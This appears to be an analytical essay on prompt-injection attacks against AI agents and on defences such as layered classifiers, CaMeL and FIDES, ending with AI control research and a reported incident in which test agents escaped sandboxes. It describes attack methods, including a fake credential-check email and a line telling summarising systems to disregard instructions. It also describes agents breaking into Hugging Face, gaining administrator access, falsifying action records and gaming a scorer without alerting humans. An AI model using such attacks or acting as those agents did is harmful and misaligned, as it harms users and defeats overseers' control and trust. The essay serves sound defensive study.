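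The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, so the attempts cannot be both independent and equally likely to succeed in every test case. The results fit much better if attacks never succeed in 37% of the cases and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. When cases differ like this, the true rate for repeated attempts is lower than the formula predicts, because attacks succeed early in the easy cases and further attempts there add nothing. Attempts may also resemble one another, so that a model that resists one trick also resists its variants. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers about as well, and an attack that fails 100 times in a given case might still succeed on the thousandth attempt.

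A later test shows the same unevenness directly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen, with 200 attacks on each. Of the 2,800 attacks, 15 succeeded, a rate of 0.54%. All 15 successes came in a single scenario, where about one attack in thirteen worked. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread across about nine of the 14.

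This weakens the arithmetic behind the 99% argument more than the argument itself. An attacker who succeeds in 63% of cases within 100 attempts is still doing well. But an average rate is a poor guide to the risk of any one deployment. A company whose assistant resembles the one vulnerable scenario faces a risk well above the 0.54% average, while a company whose assistant resembles the others faces a risk below it. Neither can tell from the average which position it is in, but an attacker with many companies to choose from can try them all.

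### Attackers who revise

The formula can also err in the other direction. It holds *p* constant, but a good attacker learns from each failure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or with a generic attack program. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and revised after each failure. An attacker tries several texts, keeps those that work best and writes new versions of them. The team automated this process with several kinds of software and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more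 than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of the twelve defenses, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On a standard set of simulated office tasks, the stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against it, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text said that company policy required a credential check before the assistant could continue with the user's request, and the "check" was to invite the attacker into the company's chat system. Repeating the request doesn't help against this attack, because the attack looks like a step towards fulfilling it.

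Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request cannot be the cause, so MELON treats the material as containing an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it did. It did so by adding a line instructing any system that was only summarising the text to disregard the instructions in it.

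These rates show whether a well-informed expert can break a defence, so they don't predict how often someone will break it in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in tests of filters, also showed them the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely see. They warn against using the numbers to rank the defences, because they tested each one on different tasks. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

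Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much revising attack emails increases their success rate against the email assistant. They sampled 150 of their business-email scenarios in which the user had asked only for a summary, and counted an attack as successful if the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent any email. The original emails succeeded in one of the 150 scenarios (0.67%). A second copy of the same model was then used as the attacker. It had access to the assistant's standing instructions, and after each failure it received feedback from another model on which part of the deception had not worked. With three separate runs of up to 15 emails each, it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

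Most of the gain came from writing for the target rather than from persistence, since the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The test was lenient to the attacker, since an unwanted acknowledgement counted as much as a leaked contract would have. Even so, it shows that the 0.67% rate was a poor measure of safety.

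The wording of the user's instructions also matters. Another of their experiments had no attacker, only a colleague's email that combined a permitted request with an unapproved one, such as confirming a commitment to an outside vendor. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had stated that external messages needed sign-off. A rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another.

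### When the attacker is a machine

On some of the scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the human contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. So in late 2025 it was reasonable to treat skilled people as the toughest test available.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes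 rose in step with attempts throughout the contest, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-message attacks, because the contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much. But the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the contestants, and within months OpenAI had built a more skilled attacker.

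OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained only to attack. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for making a defender fail, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then had it attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest's scenarios, which had not been used in its training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human attackers succeeded in 13%.

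OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the Sol version fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test environments were new to the model, but it had trained against the same attacker. In July 2026, Gray Swan's newer benchmark, built from attacks by human contestants, gave much higher rates for the same model. Anthropic, which published the comparison, reports that a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the two tests use different kinds of attack, so the gap does not show that either number is wrong. The 0.05% rate describes how GPT-5.6 Sol performs against GPT-Red, and it may not hold for other attackers.

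### One company's figures over ten months

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed series of attack success rates, broken down by what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. When VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 with the equivalents for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, neither OpenAI nor Google had given such a breakdown.

The table below draws on that article for Opus 4.6 and on Anthropic's system cards for the rest. For each model, the first figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The agent was either writing software or operating a computer through its screen, with no safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection. Where Anthropic reported results with and without extended reasoning, the table uses the results with it.

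| Date of test | Model | Coding: attempts | Coding: scenarios | Computer use: attempts | Computer use: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 0.54% | 7.1% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 67.5% | 0.18% | 7.1% |
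| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 77.5% | 0.07% | 14.3% |
| September 2026, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 100% | – | – |
| September 2026, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 95.0% | – | – |

The tests changed along with the models, so the columns don't show a reliable trend. Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on computer use, and Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. Three months later, attackers broke its successor, Opus 4.6, in 78.6% of scenarios. The cause may have been a better attacker, a more vulnerable model or both. Yet Opus 4.6 also withstood some 6,000 emails from the public in Fernando Irarrázaval's experiment and never failed in Anthropic's coding test. Results varied more between kinds of work than between most successive models.

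Comparisons within a single month are more reliable. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same automated attacker, a Gray Swan product called Shade, in the same scenarios, and Opus 5 failed about a thirteenth as often in both kinds of work. Model size alone does not explain this improvement, since the smaller Sonnet 5 did even better in the coding test.

By September the attack success rate for Opus 5 in coding had risen almost fivefold, against what Anthropic presents as the same attacker. The likely reason is that the September tests were the first in the series to include Anthropic's classifiers, which look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and can pass them to an older model. That model, Opus 4.8, is more vulnerable to the attacks being tested, and in the coding scenarios it answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1. No attack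 succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier had let these through, so they may have contained the milder attacks.

The last two rows matter most for the 99% argument. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, with no change to the model. Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, and expects real attackers to do worse. Anthropic has still made the stronger attacker its main coding test from now on.

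Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November 2026, so these rates no longer describe the company's newest model.

### Does a second layer help?

AI companies now try to get safety from redundancy, as Victorian engineers did. Anthropic's products run probes, which inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a second classifier that checks the actions the model proposes, so an attack must get past both. If each layer missed one attack in a hundred, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would get past the pair.

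The two layers' misses are unrelated only if the attacker cannot look for texts that fool both at once. Nasr and colleagues found such texts even when they combined several filters. In Anthropic's September test, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

The results for browsing look much better. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The description of Opus 5 as nearly immune came from this test. The September card reports another zero, for Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, and explains that Anthropic had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. So this second zero shows that the layers stop attacks written for a different target. An attacker who could practise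 against auto mode itself would be a harder test, and the coding results give some reason to expect a success rate above zero.

### What falling rates show

Successive models have become much harder to fool with known attacks. The evidence is good because Gray Swan runs the same attacks on several models. On its newer benchmark, an attack's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. After Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8%, but Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the enlarged version. The best model from any other company scored 9.2%.

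The rise from 2.0% to 4.8% shows the weakness of such numbers, since it probably reflects the newer attacks and not any change in Opus 5. A benchmark tests only a sample of the attacks that people have already thought of. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of attack, which imitates the model's own private reasoning, with success rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1. Any failure rate calculated for GPT-5.1 before that discovery would have left this attack out. Training has since brought the attack's success rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement doesn't show how well the model would resist the next new kind of attack.

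Products can also fail in ways that a test of the model would miss. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, an assistant that works with the files on a user's computer, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal those files. According to VentureBeat, they hid instructions in a document disguised as a harmless add-on. The assistant followed the instructions and sent the files out through Anthropic's own web address, which the product's sandbox allowed. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest failure rate in Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

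### Rehearsing the attack

Anthropic reasonably objects that its worst results come from tests that favour the attacker, who practises on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated failures, such as 200 strange emails to one executive's assistant, may give the attacker away.

But attackers can make their failed attempts where the target cannot see them. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent, build a rough copy of the target's set-up, and practise on it until an attack works. OpenAI showed this with a vending machine in its office, which an AI agent called Vendy managed. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its aims against the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than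 $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote emails for one company's model that then also worked on two others, which suggests that the copy does not have to be very exact.

A low success rate is also less reassuring for a product with many users if attackers can test their attacks in advance. The users' assistants all run on the same model, so an email that fools one is likely to fool many of the others. An attacker who tests drafts beforehand will send only one that works. Even if just one draft in a thousand works, sending that draft to a thousand inboxes could fool many assistants, whereas about one would be fooled if each inbox had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an average that includes all the failed drafts, which the attacker never sends.

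A low success rate is most useful where attackers cannot rehearse and get few tries. Suppose a company's internal agent has instructions and tools that outsiders have never seen, and locks out a sender after ten suspicious messages. If its attackers were no better than those behind Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1's result there suggests they would succeed within those ten messages about 0.7% of the time. For an assistant on sale to the public, the results of the stronger Shade attacker are a safer starting point, even if they overstate the danger. Whether 0.7% is low enough also depends on what the agent can do once fooled. The owner of an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to read could probably accept that rate. If the assistant can forward the whole mailbox, the owner has good reason to want a limit that holds even when the model fails.

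## Can fixed limits on an agent's actions give guarantees that the model cannot?

A limit that holds even when the model fails has to come from outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the model as an untrusted component and uses ordinary software to restrict what it can do. These engineers accept the absolutist view of the model, but they do not conclude that agents are unfit for serious work. As the theorem about monitors showed, software can enforce a ban without exception when it can recognise the banned action and stop it in time. The engineers still have to work out which bans would stop the attacks that matter, and how much useful work an agent could do under them.

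### Taking away one of three things

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An ordinary email assistant has all three. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant, says that its owner wants password-reset emails forwarded to a new address, and asks it to delete the originals. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however persuasive the email is.

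The owner could remove the private data by giving the assistant a separate account for public enquiries. A fooled assistant might still send strange replies from that account, but it would have no passwords or contracts to leak. It also could not look up what the owner agreed with a supplier in March, which is the kind of help people want from an assistant.

Alternatively, the owner could let the agent read mail only from friends and colleagues. This would block attack emails from strangers, but also a new customer's first enquiry. A stranger's attack could still get through, for example if a colleague forwarded it, because mail servers can verify a sender's address but not who wrote the words.

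The owner could remove the way out by letting the assistant read everything and draft replies, then sending the replies personally. The assistant could then no longer answer mail overnight. Engineers would also have to close less obvious exits, such as an image that loads from an attacker's server and carries stolen text in its web address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit. Even with every exit closed, an attacker could still get the assistant to delete a message or leave it out of a summary, because the trifecta concerns only theft.

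Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that kind of damage as well. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to approve the agent's actions. An agent can sometimes switch which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it can search the web first and then open internal systems if the software has permanently switched off its outside communication.

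An agent that satisfies the rule may still be unsafe. Meta warns developers not to treat the rule as a "finish line", partly because users may approve a harmful action without reading it. Meta counts an email assistant as compliant if it can write only to trusted recipients. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can do harm with internal mail too, for instance by having the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action.

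### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for more limited agents. In the simplest, the model picks an action from a fixed menu, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never reads the result, so text planted in the result cannot affect it.

Another design lets the agent use what it reads, but makes the model list its tool calls beforehand. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", the model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attack hidden in a calendar entry can corrupt the body of that email, but it cannot add a recipient or a step. For sorting documents, a separate copy of the model can read each one and return only a yes or no, so a malicious file can corrupt only its own result. A design for chatbots deletes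 the user's words before the model writes its answer, which stops a car buyer from talking the chatbot into a discount.

The remaining two designs divide the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's results under names such as `$summary1`, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

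CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, fixes a flaw in this arrangement. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of the flaw in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the user's meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but a line planted in the notes can lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant still follows the plan exactly, but sends the document to the attacker.

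Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's new address in his latest email and tell him that the meeting is at ten. The privileged model, which sees only this request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's new address?", mail)
send_email(to=address, body="The meeting is at ten.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email as `mail`, with a tag that records where the email came from and who may read it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the interpreter stores as `address` and tags as derived from `mail`. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. This address came from an email, so the interpreter requires the user's approval unless the address is on a list of trusted addresses.

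None of this depends on recognising an attack. An email can still fool the quarantined model, but the policy checks where the address came from, however convincing the email was. CaMeL was the first defence Willison had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and CaMeL's designers admit that users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

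### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique with a long history in computer security. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used it at Microsoft to build a system called FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, which records who could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result's integrity label includes everyone who could have written either, and its confidentiality label includes only people who may read both. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

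Software can then enforce two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced that action, and it may send data only to people who may read everything the data came from. The second rule, which protects confidentiality, stops an attack that can succeed against a fixed plan. Suppose a user asks the assistant to reply to an email from an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text in the email could make the assistant search for secrets and encode them in the reply as invisible characters. A filter would have to recognise the encoded secrets, but a label stays on the data through any encoding. The software therefore blocks the reply, because the attacker may not read the emails the secrets came from.

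The same rule would block a legitimate request to answer a customer using information from the user's other mail, unless someone had approved releasing it. The integrity rule can be just as restrictive, because all of the planning model's decisions count as untrusted once it has read one stranger's email. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text in named variables and letting a quarantined model answer narrow questions about it. For example, the planner needs only a yes or no to find out whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still falsify that answer but can hardly fit an instruction into it.

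### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the team thought the benchmark had misclassified, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
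|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When each group is weighted by its number of tasks, the unprotected agent completed about 82% of the tasks and FIDES with policy checks completed about 52%. Some of this loss came from the model's trouble with FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

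Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with newer models. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of task runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5, but turning the checks on reduced this to 37.5% with either model. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the checks, and none in 588 with them. CaMeL still separates planning from reading when its checks are off, so this separation alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. The checks stopped the rest but nearly halved the share of task runs completed. However, these were stock attacks, and an attacker who knew about CaMeL would target what the separation doesn't protect, such as the address in Bob's email.

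In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without CaMeL in a version of AgentDojo where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for agents running on GPT-4.1. For GPT-5.5, the rate was zero even without CaMeL. They attribute this to the benchmark's attacks rather than to any general immunity.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, while summarising a software issue, learns that the issue depends on another and usefully decides to summarise both. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its original program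 allowed for it.

### What the proofs cover

If the interpreter works as intended, CaMeL's design prevents a stranger's text from adding a new kind of step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never sees that text. The text can still influence which of the plan's branches the program takes. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them, so an attacker who controlled the file could use any tool. This accounts for two of the five attacks that succeeded with the checks off.

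Longer plans give an attacker more branches to choose from. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for AgentDojo average about five tool calls, but when the same approach controls a computer through its screen, plans average 41 calls and almost as many branches.

Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tags are always right, and they found a case where they are wrong. Suppose `signed` is a secret, namely whether a contract has been signed, and a program contains these lines:

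```
a = True
b = True
if signed: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(to=outsider, body="yes")
```

If the contract has been signed, `a` becomes false and the interpreter tags it as secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `b` stays true and untagged, and the email goes out. If the contract has not been signed, `b` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the contract has been signed, even though no data tagged as secret reaches `send_email`. An attacker cannot easily exploit this leak from outside, because the model that writes the program does not read the attacker's text. The leak matters more if that model is untrustworthy.

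FIDES comes with a proof, but of a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Secret data cannot flow directly into a message, but an observer may still learn something about that data from the actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues chose this property because they thought that blocking indirect leaks as well would make agents too restricted to use.

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for a small programming language of their own. If two runs differ only in data that an observer is not allowed to see, everything the observer can see has the same probability in both, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. A corresponding result shows that untrusted data cannot affect trusted decisions. The proofs, which a computer has checked, cover the interpreter that calls the model and every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent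 is running. The guarantee has an exception, called endorsement, which lets a program explicitly declare a particular piece of untrusted data trusted.

### When the policy is wrong

A proof that software enforces a policy does not show that the policy is good. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. As O'Reilly recounts, they hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it also followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. The security controls let the data through because the server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

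Even an up-to-date policy may leave room for harm. The same O'Reilly essay argues for using ordinary code to check every action an agent proposes. In its example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and it needs a person's consent above $10,000. A forged invoice for $1.2 million fails this check, but one for $9,000 in a registered vendor's name could pass, so the limit caps the loss from each invoice without preventing fraud.

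Policies for agents are also harder to write than policies for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can ask for permissions once, but the permissions an agent should have depend on each user request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot express this limit, so engineers have to enforce it elsewhere, such as in the messages the browser sends to the website. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

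### When the stranger is telling the truth

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation keeps out true information along with false. In their travel-refund example, if nothing in an email may influence a payment, the assistant ignores even a real approval.

Many banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES's checks are designed to stop agents from acting on untrusted text like this, so they block most of these tasks. Garby and colleagues instead let their agent endorse the file's contents, or treat them as trusted, when the user's request calls for it. With its protection always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. In 1,296 runs under attack, the protection failed twice, both times on a task to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different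 payment request. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack, but it also blocks payment of the real bill.

Garby and colleagues note that other systems, including CaMeL, have encountered the same kind of case, and they treat it as a general limit of information-flow defences. These defences track where a claim came from, but a label such as "from an email" doesn't show whether the claim is true. The owner can sometimes avoid the problem by making payment depend on the company's expense system, so that the email only has to supply a claim number to look up.

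### Is containment only probable too?

These failures support an argument that containment is probabilistic too. Sandboxes have bugs, trusted lists go out of date, and agents have escaped test environments meant to hold them. A company that relies on a fixed limit therefore depends on nobody finding a flaw in it. That company may also know less about its chances of being breached than one that relies on the model, since the second company can at least measure how often attacks on the model succeed.

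No deployed system has a zero chance of failure, but repeated attempts affect a model differently from fixed limits. If attempts to fool a model are independent, one of them will almost certainly succeed eventually. With fixed limits, the chance that the system carries out an action its owner meant to forbid is at most the chance that the policy, or the software enforcing it, has a flaw the attacker can use. This holds however many emails the attacker sends. More attempts help only if they help the attacker find such a flaw.

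Engineers can also find such flaws and remove them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one CaMeL agent passes work to another. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

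To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, including those that had worked when each agent ran CaMeL on its own. The fix does not depend on an attack's wording, because the receiving agent's planner no longer sees the planted text. Training rarely gives protection that holds for every wording. When OpenAI trained its models against attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, they succeeded far less often, but some wordings still worked.

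The repaired system still uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same tagging errors that Garby and colleagues found. Their own machine-checked system rules out such errors, but its guarantee assumes that developers label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. The system would not have stopped the attack on Salesforce if its policy had also listed the expired domain as trusted.

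## What changes when the agent itself may work against its operators?

CaMeL and FIDES protect a user from outside attackers but offer less protection from the model that writes the plan, which can propose any step the policy allows.

AI control research assumes that the model itself may be an adversary. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describe its aim as ensuring that a company's safety measures prevent unacceptable outcomes even if its models deliberately try to subvert those measures. Alignment research, by contrast, tries to give models goals that their developers would endorse. Control researchers hope that this works but plan for the case where it has failed.

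The operator limits what the model can reach, watches what it does, and stops it if it is caught misbehaving. Suppose a company fears that its email assistant might leak contracts on purpose. It could let the assistant draft replies, have a person read every message with an attachment, and withdraw the assistant after one attempted leak. A hostile assistant might still get a damaging sentence past the reader. The company accepts that risk if the likely harm is small and the assistant's work is useful enough to justify it. So control researchers share the absolutist's distrust of the model, but they tolerate some risk of failure.

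### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

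Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt examining the records. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

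Within hours, some of the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, rather than to get answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

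Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some agents also falsified parts of their own action records, in small tests apparently aimed at the scorer rather than people.

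OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, but agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

### What the incident does to each framing

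The sandbox was a deterministic safeguard, and OpenAI had tested it. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. The difficulty of finding such a flaw protects much better against a stranger who can only send emails than against thousands of agents that are good at finding software flaws and can share what they find.

Still, OpenAI had not chosen the strictest limit. Readers of Cotra's account asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on fully disconnected machines. That would have closed this route, but the agents could no longer have conveniently downloaded packages. Simple limits can also fail through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told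 the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

The incident is also a problem for the probabilistic view, because OpenAI had safeguards that would have lowered the odds of an attack but did not use them in these tests. In later ExploitGym runs, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also reports that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what this meant. California has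 since sued OpenAI over the attack.

Cotra told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that companies can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months the agents inside it will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will look for the remaining holes. She wants researchers to learn how to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and governments to enforce common minimum standards. METR has called for independent inquiries into how training produced the motives behind such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

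Her argument depends on agents improving faster than sandboxes. That is plausible but uncertain, because defenders can use the same agents to find holes first, and OpenAI says it is investing in this. But the argument doesn't require every sandbox to fail. If motivated agents need only one flaw among all the services a company runs, reducing their motive protects even the services nobody has thought to secure.

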